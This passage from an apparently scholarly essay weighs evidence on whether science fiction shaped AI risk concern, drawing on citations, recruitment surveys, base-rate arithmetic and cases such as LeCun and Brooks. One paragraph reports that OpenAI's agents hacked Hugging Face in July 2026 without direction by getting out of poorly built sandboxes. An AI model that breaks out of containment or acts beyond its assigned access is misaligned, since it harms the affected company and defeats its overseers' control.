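A critic could plausibly object that this evidence is weak, because authors who wanted academics to listen had good reason to leave out their fictional sources. Bostrom said that academics avoided the subject for fear of its association with science fiction. Leaving those sources out would not have required dishonesty, since the MacRobertses found that most influence goes uncited even when there is nothing embarrassing about it.

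As it stands, though, the objection fits any evidence, because citing a story counts as a sign of influence and not citing one counts as a sign that the author is hiding the influence. To be worth testing, the objection has to predict something that would not be true if the author had got the idea elsewhere.

If the founders of AI risk concern were hiding a debt to fiction, we would expect the same person to credit it informally and omit it in academic work. Yudkowsky is the one fairly good example. In a 2000 letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, he credited *A Fire Upon the Deep* with the point about self-improving minds, but in his 2008 academic chapter he credited the intelligence explosion to Good. Academic custom would also explain the difference, because scholars cite the earliest clear statement of an argument. Good, a statistician, published his in 1965, before the novel appeared, and stated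 the reasoning directly.

Critics might also point to how later writers cut their quotations, which at first seems to support their objection. Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute when he compiled his timeline, quotes Turing's sentence about machines taking control but replaces the words about *Erewhon* with an ellipsis. Barrat complains that people leave out parts of Good's paragraph and restores the parts he cares about, but stops before the sentences about science fiction. A reader who knew Turing and Good only from such quotations would not learn that either had mentioned fiction.

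But Vinge makes the same cut, ending his long quotation from Good at the word "control" and putting an ellipsis where the remark about science fiction begins. He presumably dropped the remark because he was quoting Good for the argument, which was complete by then, and the others may well have done the same. He can't have been embarrassed by it, because he cites nine stories in the same essay and argues that novelists saw the future first, a point the remark would have helped him make. A post on the blog flyingpenguin does keep both sentences of the remark, and adds that Mary Shelley had a very good reason to invent science fiction.

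The quotations may be more useful for tracing who read whom. A repeated misprint often shows that an author copied a reference from an intermediate work. In the online text of Vinge's essay, Good's definition contains a doubled word, "any any man". Someone who quoted Good with the same slip, or joined the same two passages with the same ellipsis, would almost certainly have taken the quotation from Vinge. That author would have cited Good, a statistician, after reading the passage in an essay by Vinge, a novelist. This would be the kind of hidden source the critics suspect, although the author may not have meant to hide it.

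The objection also implies that credits to fiction should become more common once the subject is respectable. By 2025 it was, and authors did begin to use fiction openly, but still to explain things. Neither Amodei nor Yudkowsky and Soares said that a story had given them the idea, though they had little reason left to hide it. This is some evidence against deliberate hiding, but not against influences the authors have forgotten, and people easily forget where they learned things.

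Drafts would be better evidence than any published text. If an early version of Bostrom's 2002 paper cited a novel for the danger of a badly stated goal, and the published version cited nothing, the change would need explaining. So would a letter in which an editor or colleague advised an author to take the science fiction out. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both discussed their ideas on the Extropians' mailing list before publishing them, so its messages are an easier substitute for drafts. For each claim in the 2002 paper and the 2008 chapter, a researcher could find the first message in which its author made it, and check whether that message mentions a story where the published text gives a reference.

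## Surveys and interviews about what researchers read and what moved them

Documents and reference lists cover only a handful of founders, whose histories may be unusual. Researchers have also questioned larger groups, including AI researchers in general and people who started working on AI risk after the founders had built the field. Their answers depend on memory, which is unreliable, but they can show how people came to the subject in ways that the biographies of four founders would miss.

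### Twenty AI researchers on their leisure reading

The closest study is *What AI researchers read* (2022), for which Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about what they read for pleasure and combined the answers with evidence others had gathered. McCarty (2022) noted in *AI & SF?* that people had remarked on the link between AI and science fiction for decades, but Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard found that empirical studies were lacking.

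They called their study a pilot, and its main result is a classification of six areas in which literature plays a role in AI research. The examples come from Dillon's shorter account in *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (2022).

- Research focus. One researcher said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* fed into his or her team's work on network technology. The team already had its research ideas, but the book made them think about a cooler interface. Another, who worked on computers that respond to emotion, said Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of how people behave.
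- Career choice. One researcher named Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics, like Asimov's robot psychologist Susan Calvin.
- Community formation. A major British AI centre named two of its communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a signal that she ought to read them.
- Science communication. Researchers have to deal with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* when they talk to the public, either as examples or to explain why the science is nothing like them.
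- Ethical thinking. One researcher used Andrei Tarkovsky's films to think about minds, and another credited *Madame Bovary* with making them more self-aware about ethics.
- Modelling of futures. People mentioned Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy, Banks's Culture novels, and the Bloomsbury group of writers and artists as a model for life after work.

In Dillon's examples, Asimov motivated a career and *The Terminator* serves as a contrast. But none of these examples shows a researcher getting a belief about the dangers of AI from a story. The interviewees mostly brought up futures that people might like to live in.

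Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's study tells us little about whether fiction contributed to concern about AI risk, because they chose participants who did AI research, not participants who worried about its dangers.

Dillon says that claims of direct influence are very rare and often turn out to be apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though he gets credit for inventing it in a story. Clarke's fiction did influence Marvin Minsky, who spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying and failing to design a pulley for a space elevator.

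She also says further research must test the six categories in other fields, with other groups and with stories in other media. She worries that a shared canon, which seems to be mostly by white Anglo-American men, may help some people into the field and keep others out.

Twenty interviews can show that a kind of influence exists, but not how common it is. If one AI researcher in seven had become worried about AI through a novel, a random sample of twenty would include none of them about 5 percent of the time. This sample may also overrepresent keen readers, who are probably more willing to be interviewed about their reading. Dillon reports both how often each work came up and how many people mentioned it, which is useful because one person can mention Asimov many times.

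Researchers have used similar methods to study people in other sciences. *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers* used interviews with fourteen people at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center to look for the factors behind their choice of career. The researchers coded the transcripts independently, line by line, before comparing results, which reduces the risk that one person's hopes will shape the findings. *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations* (2022) reports a survey of 239 people at Britain's National Astronomy Meeting. Of these, 93 percent liked or loved science fiction, and 69 percent believed it had influenced their life or career choices.

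Science fiction fans were probably more likely to fill in that form. Even so, the astronomers show that a genre can steer many people into a science without supplying its conclusions, such as the existence of black holes.

### How recruits reached the field

The closest thing to a survey of people who work on AI risk comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them are longtermists, who give great weight to how present actions affect the far future. In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds longtermist work, surveyed people who did such work or were interested in it. Its staff invited 242 people whom they or their advisers expected to have especially valuable careers, and 217 replied. Each received $200 for a form that probably took about three hours. Many worked on AI risk or planned to,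 but others had chosen biosecurity or growing the movement, so the results are not about AI alone.

Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, first asked people for their "origin story" in a paragraph or two, then asked how they had first learned about effective altruism or ideas close to it. Those related ideas were most often Nick Bostrom's work on existential risk or the study of clear reasoning promoted by Yudkowsky's website LessWrong. Rose sorted the answers by hand.

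The most common first source was a friend, partner or relative, at about 26 percent. The share rose to 36 percent, or 79 of the 217, when Rose counted every case in which such a person played any part. Classes at school or university accounted for about 4 percent, more than Bostrom's own work, which surprised Open Philanthropy. That 4 percent is only about nine people, and a commenter on the results put its plausible range at roughly 2 to 8 percent.

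Rose also asked people what had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with siblings or classmates from similar circumstances. They listed 867 factors. About 62 percent, such as a supportive family, fitted no specific category. Among the rest, Open Philanthropy gave organisations roughly 40 percent of the credit, particular people 30 percent, and books, blog posts and other written works 15 percent. The works of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Peter Singer, a philosopher known for writing on poverty and animals, scored well on every measure of influence Rose used.

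A larger and less selective survey had similar results. In *EA Survey 2020*, David Moss, Jacob Schmiess and David Reinstein reported that 1,912 people answered the question "Where did you first hear about Effective Altruism?" About 16 percent said a personal contact, 13 percent said the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and 9 percent chose "Book, article, or blog post". In *EA Survey 2022*, 58 percent of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important for getting involved, 44 percent said personal contact and 37 percent said local groups.

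These figures are evidence against the idea that people typically join by reading a novel alone. They are much weaker evidence about the influence of fiction and argument, because the answers only identify channels, such as personal contact. A friend might explain I. J. Good's reasoning about self-improving machines or lend someone a copy of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and both would count as personal contact. None of the questions was about whether an argument persuaded anyone.

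These surveys also ask how people came to join a movement rather than how they came to worry about AI. Someone might join because of Singer's writing on famine and start worrying about AI three years later, at a local group meeting. The survey would record Singer as that person's first source, though he had nothing to do with the worry.

### The Harry Potter novel

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, is the only work of fiction that clearly shows up in these surveys. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first chapter to 28 February 2010 and its last to 14 March 2015. Harry, raised by a scientist, investigates magic by experiment and lectures his friends on errors of reasoning. The story contains almost nothing about AI. Near the end, though, Harry has to swear a magical vow not to destroy the world, which readers may well connect with Yudkowsky's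 other work.

In LessWrong's 2013 survey, 400 people, or 24.4 percent of respondents, said the novel had referred them to the site, and 55.7 percent had read all of it. In 2020, Open Philanthropy found that a somewhat larger share of its respondents than of those in the general survey of effective altruists had come through LessWrong or the novel. The same year, Underwood cited it in *When can Writing Fiction Change the World?* as a clear example of a novel with an important effect, because he suspected that many of his readers had joined through it.

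The survey figures support Underwood's guess, though insiders can misjudge their own community. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that alignment researchers wrongly predicted their peers' views on a central question, whether alignment research would speed up AI.

The 24.4 percent figure is evidence that fiction recruits people to AI risk, but the novel in question was about a school for wizards rather than AI. It could lead a reader to LessWrong, where the claim that a self-improving AI might be deadly came from Yudkowsky's essays.

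The novel might also lead readers to trust its author. After spending a very long book with a brilliant boy who sees what the adults around him miss, they might accept the author's arguments about AI more readily than they would accept the same arguments from a stranger. The novel would then have influenced their beliefs even though it contains no argument about AI. This influence would be hard to detect, since readers would remember being persuaded by the essays.

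Some people had found the novel through a friend. If the friend mentioned it in passing and the reader then loved it and went on to LessWrong, Rose credited the novel. Rose credited the friend only if they had contributed a lot to the experience, reasoning that anyone could have mentioned the novel but nothing else could have replaced it. This is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, much like the test of influence used for Szilard and Wells, and Rose admitted that the distinction might be inconsistent.

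People who want recruits have since handed the book out. Mikhail Samin ran a crowdfunding campaign to print 21,000 copies in Russian. From December 2022, his project also sent copies to winners of school olympiads who asked for them, often with Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* or Toby Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*. If one of these students later goes to work on AI risk, their answer to a question about "the book that got you interested" will not show which book convinced them.

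To tell whether the novel taught readers to worry about AI or only led them to a site that persuaded them, a survey has to ask what they thought about AI before they read the novel, when they finished it, and after they had spent time on the site. Readers who were already worried when they started got the belief elsewhere. Those who finished the novel unworried and changed their minds after a year of reading essays were recruited by the novel and persuaded later. Only a change of opinion between starting and finishing the novel would be evidence that the story itself taught AI risk concern, and even then other reading during those months could also explain the change.

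The 2013 survey allows a cruder check, because respondents also named the disaster they thought most likely to kill most of humanity before 2100. Anyone with the raw replies could see whether people who found the site through the novel chose AI more often than people who came by other routes. If they did not, the novel probably brought in readers without making them more worried about AI than the site's other visitors.

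### What the answers leave out

Fiction usually has no box of its own, so a survey can record a novel's influence and hide it at the same time.

| Question | Where the answer "a novel" ends up |
|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2013: what referred you to the site? | The Harry Potter novel has its own answer |
| Open Philanthropy: how did you first learn of these ideas? | The Harry Potter novel has its own tag |
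| Open Philanthropy: how did each of 34 listed influences affect you? | The Harry Potter novel presumably falls under Yudkowsky's works, together with his essays |
| Open Philanthropy: what most increased the good you expect to do? | Most novels fall among the uncategorised factors, with family and temperament |
| *EA Survey 2020*: where did you first hear of the movement? | The Harry Potter novel is inside "LessWrong", and other novels could be under "Book, article, or blog post" or "Other" |

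Respondents are also more likely to forget an influence that is missing from the list. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second among its own respondents when they chose from a list that included it, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they had to think of influences unaided. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth contradicted themselves, naming one organisation, written work or forum as a top factor in the open question and then preferring a different one when they saw the list. The list may have reminded some of them of something important, but Rose suspected that others had answered the easier question of what they liked instead of what had helped them. A list that included science fiction could inflate its apparent influence in the same way.

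Respondents may also have adjusted their answers because of who would see them. Rose notes that the survey was not anonymous to Open Philanthropy, which might later decide on their grants. Respondents who wanted to look serious had some reason to name *Superintelligence* ahead of a film.

How people find a survey also affects its results. In 2020, a quarter of respondents to the general survey of effective altruists had followed a link from 80,000 Hours. When Moss, Schmiess and Reinstein excluded them, the share who had first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours fell from 12.8 percent to about 8 percent. They consider this an over-correction, since the people most influenced by an organisation are also the most likely to hear of a survey through it. LessWrong's surveys have the same problem, because the people who answer them are those who stayed on the site.

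Every survey of this kind reaches only people who got involved. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, calls the results "primarily data about success stories". They leave out anyone who saw *The Terminator*, decided that worry about AI was for film fans, and went into other work. If science fiction puts off as many people as it attracts, these surveys would show only the people it attracted.

Later recruits are also a poor guide to the founders. Half of Rose's respondents first met these ideas in 2015 or later, when they could read *Superintelligence*, apply to 80,000 Hours for advice and join a student group at Oxford or Stanford. When Yudkowsky opened Vinge's collection in 1996, no organisation was devoted to AI risk, so fiction might have mattered much more then than it does now, when it ranks below organisations and friends. It may instead have mattered less, since the founders had to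 work out much of what later recruits could read in a few evenings. The Harry Potter novel came too late to recruit Bostrom or Tallinn.

The last difficulty is the wording of the questions. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories* draws on an earlier survey of effective altruists, which had one question on where they first heard of the movement and another on what was important in "getting you into" it. Friends were the first source for 126 people, but 237 said personal contact was important in getting them involved. For many people, then, personal contact mattered even though they first heard of the movement elsewhere. The piece also distinguishes people whom friends convinced from people who already agreed with the ideas and only heard the name from a friend. Neither question separates these two groups, and getting into a movement is not the same as coming to believe something.

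### Three better questions

A survey that asked about the belief itself, and about one stage at a time, could avoid most of these faults. Three questions would be enough, in this order:

1. When did you first come across the idea that advanced AI might escape human control and cause a catastrophe? Give the year as nearly as you can, and say what you were reading, watching or discussing, and whether you believed it at the time.
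2. In what year, if ever, did you first think this danger serious enough that someone should work on it now? What had you read, watched, heard or worked on in the year before that, and which of those things could you have missed and still have come to think so?
3. Had any stories, in any medium, affected your thinking about AI by then, or led you towards or away from the subject? For each one, say whether it gave you the idea, made the danger seem more likely or less likely, led you to a person, book or website, or did something else.

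One hypothetical respondent first met the idea in a LessWrong essay in 2012, was convinced in 2013 after reading many more, and says in reply to the third question that the Harry Potter novel led her to the site. Another met the idea in *Terminator 2* in 1991 but didn't believe it until *Superintelligence* persuaded him in 2014. An ordinary survey might record both as having come to the idea through a book or a blog. These questions would show that fiction led the first person to the site where she was convinced, and introduced the second to the idea 23 years before he accepted it.

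The first two questions don't list possible answers, so they don't suggest a cause. The second includes "if ever" so that people who never became worried can answer it. The third does list answers, and it comes last so that it can't influence responses to the other two. It also lets people say that a story made the danger seem less likely, which would catch the effect that heroic endings may have had on the young Yudkowsky.

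To measure how much a list changes the answers, a researcher could ask respondents to choose their influences from a list, and randomly assign half of them a version that includes novels and films. The other half would see the same list without them, plus a space to write in other influences. If 30 percent chose fiction from the list and 5 percent wrote it in, both figures would be poor estimates, but readers would know how far apart they were.

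None of this would take much effort, since the organiser of the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) already adds questions for the site's staff, according to the survey's announcement. Forgetting would still affect answers to the first question, because many people must have met the idea as children.

To find out what moved researchers, it is better to start before they have made up their minds. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* draws on interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer later looked at which conversations had lasting effects months afterwards. In this kind of study, the researcher knows what each person heard and when, and doesn't have to rely on anyone's account years later. The same could be done with fiction by asking first-year computer science students what they have read and seen and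 what they think about AI, then asking them again when they graduate.

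## Comparing readers and non-readers of science fiction

Surveys of people who work on AI risk can show how many of them read science fiction, but finding out whether the reading mattered also requires knowing how many of their unworried colleagues read it. Critics could cite as evidence that Stuart Russell read a lot of science fiction as a child and that Eliezer Yudkowsky grew up on it. The value of that evidence depends on how common science fiction readers are among similar people.

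### How little a reading habit proves

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people worry about AI and that reading science fiction caused the worry of 20 of them. If 80 percent of the other 80 people, or 64, also read science fiction, there are 84 readers in all. Reading caused the worry of 20 of those 84, or about 24 percent. So a historian who puts the chance that science fiction caused someone's concern at 20 percent should raise it only to about 24 percent on learning that the person read it. A historian who started at 50 percent should raise it to about 56 percent.

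The result changes a great deal if fewer people read the genre. Starting from 20 percent each time:

| Share of similar people who read science fiction anyway | Chance that fiction caused the concern, once we know the person read it |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 24 percent |
| 50 percent | 33 percent |
| 20 percent | 56 percent |
| 5 percent | 83 percent |

The base rate for reading science fiction should come from people like the founders, not the public. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* describes the genre as a literature of young men in the 1950s and 1960s that has since gained broader appeal. A boy who programmed computers in the 1970s was therefore much more likely to read it than the average person. Nobody has measured the rate among AI researchers of Russell's or Yudkowsky's age. Nearly all the British astronomers who answered a survey about the genre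 were fans, so an estimate of 80 percent may be too low.

Not reading science fiction is much stronger evidence than reading it. In the example, the 16 people who read none all got their worry elsewhere, so learning that someone is in this group cuts the chance that science fiction caused their worry from 20 percent to zero. This applies only to direct influence.

A rarer and more specific trace can raise the chance much further. Suppose that one in four of the people whom fiction made worried left a dated note that mentions a particular story beside the idea, and that only one in a hundred of the others did. Among the 100 worried people, that gives 5 notes from the first group and 0.8 on average from the second. The chance that fiction caused the worry is then 5 in 5.8, or about 86 percent, for someone who left a note. For someone who did not, it is about 16 percent, only slightly below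 the initial 20 percent, because most people whom a book influences never write it down.

A trace of science fiction in someone's writing also has to be relevant to the claim being tested. Yudkowsky borrowed the term "the Powers" from Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, but he might have done so whether the novel frightened or thrilled him, and the borrowing alone doesn't show which.

### Evidence a claim must pass

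Social scientists who study single cases use the same reasoning without the numbers. In a 1997 guide to methods for students, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera classified tests by what passing or failing them shows. A hypothesis must pass a "hoop test" to survive, but passing does little to confirm it. For direct influence, the hoop test is that the person encountered the story before having the idea. A "smoking gun", such as a dated note in which a person credits a story with a new idea, nearly settles the matter. Failing to find one is only weak evidence against influence, because such evidence has usually disappeared by the time anyone looks.

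Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software designer, has a very good record of his early exposure to science fiction. *Learning about the Future from 2001* (Wolfram 2018) describes the cinema programme he kept from a 1968 showing of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, on which he wrote, aged eight, where and when he saw the film. He says the film influenced, to varying degrees, people like him who went on to build some of what it predicted. When he launched the question-answering system Wolfram|Alpha in 2009, one of its failure messages paid homage to the film. The programme passes the hoop test, but it shows only that he saw the film. If he had also written on it that he now wanted to build a talking computer, it would have been smoking-gun evidence that the film influenced his choice of career.

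Rodney Brooks's case shows the usefulness of a hoop test, because the natural assumption that *2001* drew him to AI fails it. Brooks is an Australian roboticist who ran the AI laboratory at MIT and co-founded the company iRobot. O'Reilly's *From HAL to Kismet* quotes his book *Flesh and Machines*, in which he called 12 January 1992, the day the film's computer HAL comes to life, "the most important imaginary event in my life".

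But Brooks was building machines before the film came out. In the *Rodney Brooks* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that he was born at the end of 1954 and still has two children's books from 1961, one on electricity and the other on robots and "giant brains". He guessed that his mother bought them in 1962 or 1963. At eight or nine he learned to build simple circuits from them, and he spent the rest of his childhood trying to build the robots in the pictures. Jackson mentions the same two books in *Rodney Brooks is trying to build a human*, a profile from about 1999, and says that Brooks finished a noughts-and-crosses machine at twelve. Salon (2002) quotes his boast that it played "flawlessly". He turned thirteen at the end of 1967, a few months before *2001* opened in April 1968.

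The film therefore can't have started his interest in intelligent machines, though it may have changed what he wanted to build. In *Flesh and Machines* he wrote that his student Cynthia Breazeal had "delivered on the promise of HAL" in 2000 with Kismet, a robot head that held conversations with people. Some pictures in his children's book showed human-shaped robots welding under the sea, and Brooks remarked that these weren't real robots but what people of the time imagined robots would be. He got his first idea of a robot from nonfiction, but the illustrator may well have drawn on stories.

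### Yann LeCun and HAL

Yann LeCun is a better example of someone whom *2001* drew to AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. Liberty Science Center's *Yann LeCun* reports that he traces his interest in machine intelligence to a childhood fascination with HAL, and ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?* says the film made him curious about AI. LeCun, born in 1960, was seven or eight when it came out. In AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he pointed out that the room was deliberately decorated only with pictures from *2001*.

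LeCun says a film about a murderous computer motivated his career. His testimony is specific, and he has no motive to invent the link. But the film did not make him afraid of AI. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and calls him the only one of the three prizewinners who is not deeply concerned.

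LeCun must have recognized the danger in the film, because he explains HAL much as Russell does. On the podcast he called the killings an example of "value misalignment", in which a machine given an objective without constraints, such as a rule against killing people, does damaging things to achieve it. He would not ask HAL to keep secrets, because he thinks the conflict between secrecy and its mission makes it malfunction. But he thought it was too early to ask how to set such a machine's objectives, because nobody yet had a design for a machine that pursued objectives on its own.

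LeCun therefore holds two of the four beliefs that make up AI risk concern. He accepts that a capable machine with a badly stated goal would be dangerous, and he says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that there is "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. He rejects the belief in fast self-improvement. On 12 October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that AI develops gradually in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule humanity (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also rejects the urgency. In *Will Learning Machines Take Over the World?* (2024), an article for young readers, he called the control of AI a modern "bogeyman" and argued that intelligence does not bring a will to dominate, and that designers can give machines core objectives that they cannot violate or modify.

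The two beliefs he accepts are the ones *2001* illustrates best. He disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about how fast AI will improve and how hard it will be to control, and the film offers little evidence on either question.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone directing them to. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He explains HAL in almost the same way, as a machine that pursued its instructions after people had set it up badly. He takes this to mean that competent engineers can prevent such accidents, while many worried researchers would draw the opposite lesson from the same explanation.

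In Seoul, LeCun also said that AI taking over the world was only science fiction. He owes his career to a science fiction film, but he doesn't contradict himself by using the label as a dismissal, because he is judging the forecast rather than tracing its origin. His example shows that people who dismiss AI risk as science fiction may know and love the genre.

### The four cells

A fair comparison needs all four combinations of reading and worry. These are people whose reading and views are both on record, if only through their own statements:

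| | Worried that AI could escape control | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Read or watched science fiction when young | Yudkowsky, Russell, Anders Sandberg | LeCun, Brooks, Adam Becker |
| Says he read none when young | Nick Bostrom | |

Museum of the Moving Image's *The Spark* says that Sandberg, Bostrom's former colleague, was "hooked" when he saw *2001* on Swedish television as a teenager, that he has returned to it repeatedly, and that it has informed his research. *2001* appears in both columns of the top row. Brooks is on the right because he argued in 2014 that worrying about malevolent AI arising in the next few hundred years was a mistake. In *Flesh and Machines* he called HAL a murdering psychopath, but added that "for me there was little to regret in that", because HAL was alive.

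Jaan Tallinn is not in the table because he likes science fiction but hasn't said whether he read any before he found Yudkowsky. Hinton and Bengio, who are plainly worried, are also left out because they explain their concern without relying on stories or saying what they read as boys.

Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds late about how soon machines might match or surpass people. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He told MIT Technology Review that GPT-4 had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but held far more knowledge than any one person, so its way of learning might be better than the brain's. He added that copies of such a model can immediately share whatever any of them learns. Bengio said that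 ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had convinced him that human-level machines might come much sooner than he had assumed. Both gave these accounts within months of changing their minds, so their memories had had little time to change.

They have since held to these views. In late 2024 Hinton estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI without goals of its own.

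The three prizewinners, all experts in the same methods, make a small comparison group. The one known to have loved a film about a killer computer is the one who isn't worried. This proves little, because there are only three of them and the childhood reading of two is unknown, but it runs against the simplest form of the critics' claim.

Thousands of AI researchers may have read no science fiction and not worry about AI, but their cell is empty because journalists don't ask unworried people what they read. A list of only worried people can mislead. In another invented example, 80 of 100 researchers read science fiction and 20 don't, and one in five of each group worries about AI. There are then 16 worried readers and 4 worried non-readers. A critic who looked only at the worried researchers would find that 80 percent of them read science fiction, even though reading it made no difference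 to whether they worried.

If reading did matter, 16 of the 80 readers might have worried but only 1 of the 20 non-readers, which would be rates of 20 percent and 5 percent. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 4 of the 80 readers would have worried anyway, and the other 12 would have worried because of their reading. A historian could then put the chance that reading caused any one reader's worry at about 75 percent. But the groups may well differ in other ways. A child who enjoys thinking about the distant future may, for that reason, both read science fiction and later worry about AI.

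### When one film moves people in opposite directions

Critics can reply that LeCun doesn't count against them, because a film that inspires one viewer may frighten another. That reasoning is correct. Smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. Likewise, an unworried viewer rules out only the claim that science fiction is enough by itself to make people worry, which few critics would defend. LeCun is good evidence that stories can influence researchers, though he went on to build AI.

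Science fiction could influence readers in opposite directions without changing a survey's overall result. If stories alarmed ten researchers who would otherwise have been calm and reassured ten who would otherwise have worried, the share of worried readers would be the same as if none of them had read the stories.

This reply, however, makes the claim of influence untestable. If a story can lead to fear, enthusiasm or nothing, a worried reader is no better evidence for its influence than an unworried one. To test the claim, a critic has to say in advance which readers a story should frighten, or find evidence that it frightened a particular person.

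In the top row of the table, Yudkowsky, Russell, LeCun and Brooks all wanted to build intelligent machines when they were young, which weakens the critics' case. If science fiction had any common effect on these four, it was probably to make them keen on building such machines. Russell and Yudkowsky became worried years later, so whatever set them apart from LeCun and Brooks must also have come later, or been a difference in temperament that the stories didn't create.

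### Experiments on the public

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems because they decide who is given a story. The best-known experiment on fiction and intelligent machines concerns autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents of a ban accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public.

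In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects opinions about autonomous weapons. They also summarised their results on the website Good Authority. They showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular science fiction films and series, and asked which they had seen and what they thought about autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, which reminded them of killer robots in fiction before they gave their opinions. Young and Carpenter also tested the effect of the label "killer robots".

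Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen many science fiction films were more opposed to the weapons, and the most devoted fans were even more opposed if they had answered the questions about films first. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

Young and Carpenter's summary gives no effect sizes. With two groups of 500 and opinion evenly split, the margin of error on the difference between them is about six percentage points either way, so a reminder that moved opinion by three or four points would usually have gone undetected. The result for fans is less certain because it rests on fewer people. If the most devoted fans made up a tenth of the sample, there would be about 50 in each group, and the margin would be about 20 points.

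The link between watching films and opposing the weapons is also a correlation, because people chose which films to watch. People who already distrust military technology may enjoy stories in which it goes wrong. The experiment randomized only the order of the questions, so it could show how remembering the films affects fans, but not what they had learned from watching them.

Other experiments have shown people stories or images. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not lower their trust in politics, although that is the usual worry about such fiction. Researchers in the United States showed people pictures of menacing film AIs. The pictures alone did not change support for AI, though pictures could have an effect when combined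 with a written argument. In another experiment, people who watched a feature film with a humanoid robot in a main role then had a clearer idea of such robots and associated them more closely with themselves. Fiction can apparently change attitudes, but often not in the direction that critics expect.

In all of these experiments, it is hard to find people whom the stories haven't already reached. Most Americans know what the Terminator is, including many who have never seen the films, so reminding them of it once more can't show what they would think in a world without the films. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst quoted in ICDS (2018), is struck by "how much the Terminator films influence debate on autonomous weapons" and wonders whether people would fear the weapons if James Cameron had never made the films. Young and Carpenter's result doesn't refute him, since specialists and politicians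 can take their vocabulary from a film even if it doesn't change public opinion.

### Why the founders are a different case

Even perfect experiments on the public would be weak evidence about the founders of AI risk concern. Most people have barely thought about autonomous weapons, so their answers may shift with the wording of a question and shift back the next day. The founders worked on AI risk for years and heard most of the objections, so a reminder of science fiction in a survey would hardly move them. But a novel they loved at twelve might have affected what they chose to study.

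An average can also miss the people who matter here. Suppose a film turns one viewer in 10,000 into someone who spends a career on the dangers of AI. A sample of 1,000 would include 0.1 such people on average, so no experiment of that size would detect the effect. Among ten million viewers, the film would produce a thousand such people, enough to found a field. The devoted fans in Young and Carpenter's sample have the viewing habits most like the founders', but the evidence about them is the weakest.

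Studying specialists directly would be more useful, as Carpenter did for the weapons campaign in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*. She interviewed leading campaigners at length and observed their events. Someone could do the same at AI safety conferences, though the interview answers would still depend on memory.

### Reaching the idea without the stories

Defenders can also argue by comparing people who came to worry about AI independently. If some of them did so without the influence of fiction, then fiction wasn't necessary for the idea. Hinton's reasons came from the performance of language models, and Bostrom says he read no science fiction when he was young.

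Hinton's route shows that a person can come to worry about AI from the evidence, so the concern could have arisen without science fiction. But it doesn't show how Yudkowsky came to worry, and he might not have done so without reading science fiction.

Hinton's route also overlapped with the founders'. The new systems changed his mind about how soon machines would surpass people. He thought this would be dangerous because a machine free to choose its own intermediate goals would soon see that having more control helps with almost any task. Bostrom had made much the same argument at length in *Superintelligence*, nine years earlier. Hinton may have worked it out for himself, but by 2023 the founders' arguments were widespread in his field, and if fiction had shaped any of them, it could have influenced him indirectly.

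Hinton and Bengio began to worry more than twenty years after Yudkowsky published his design for "Friendly AI" in 2001, when no machine could hold a conversation. Their example can't show that anyone would have worried that early without science fiction.

A better test is to look at people who saw the danger before there was any sign of it. There are several, but few of them clearly had no exposure to science fiction. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all knew stories that dealt with the danger, and Bostrom became worried after joining a mailing list with many science fiction readers. The religious editor who warned about calculating machines in 1847 wrote before most of the genre existed, though *Frankenstein* had been in print for 29 years.
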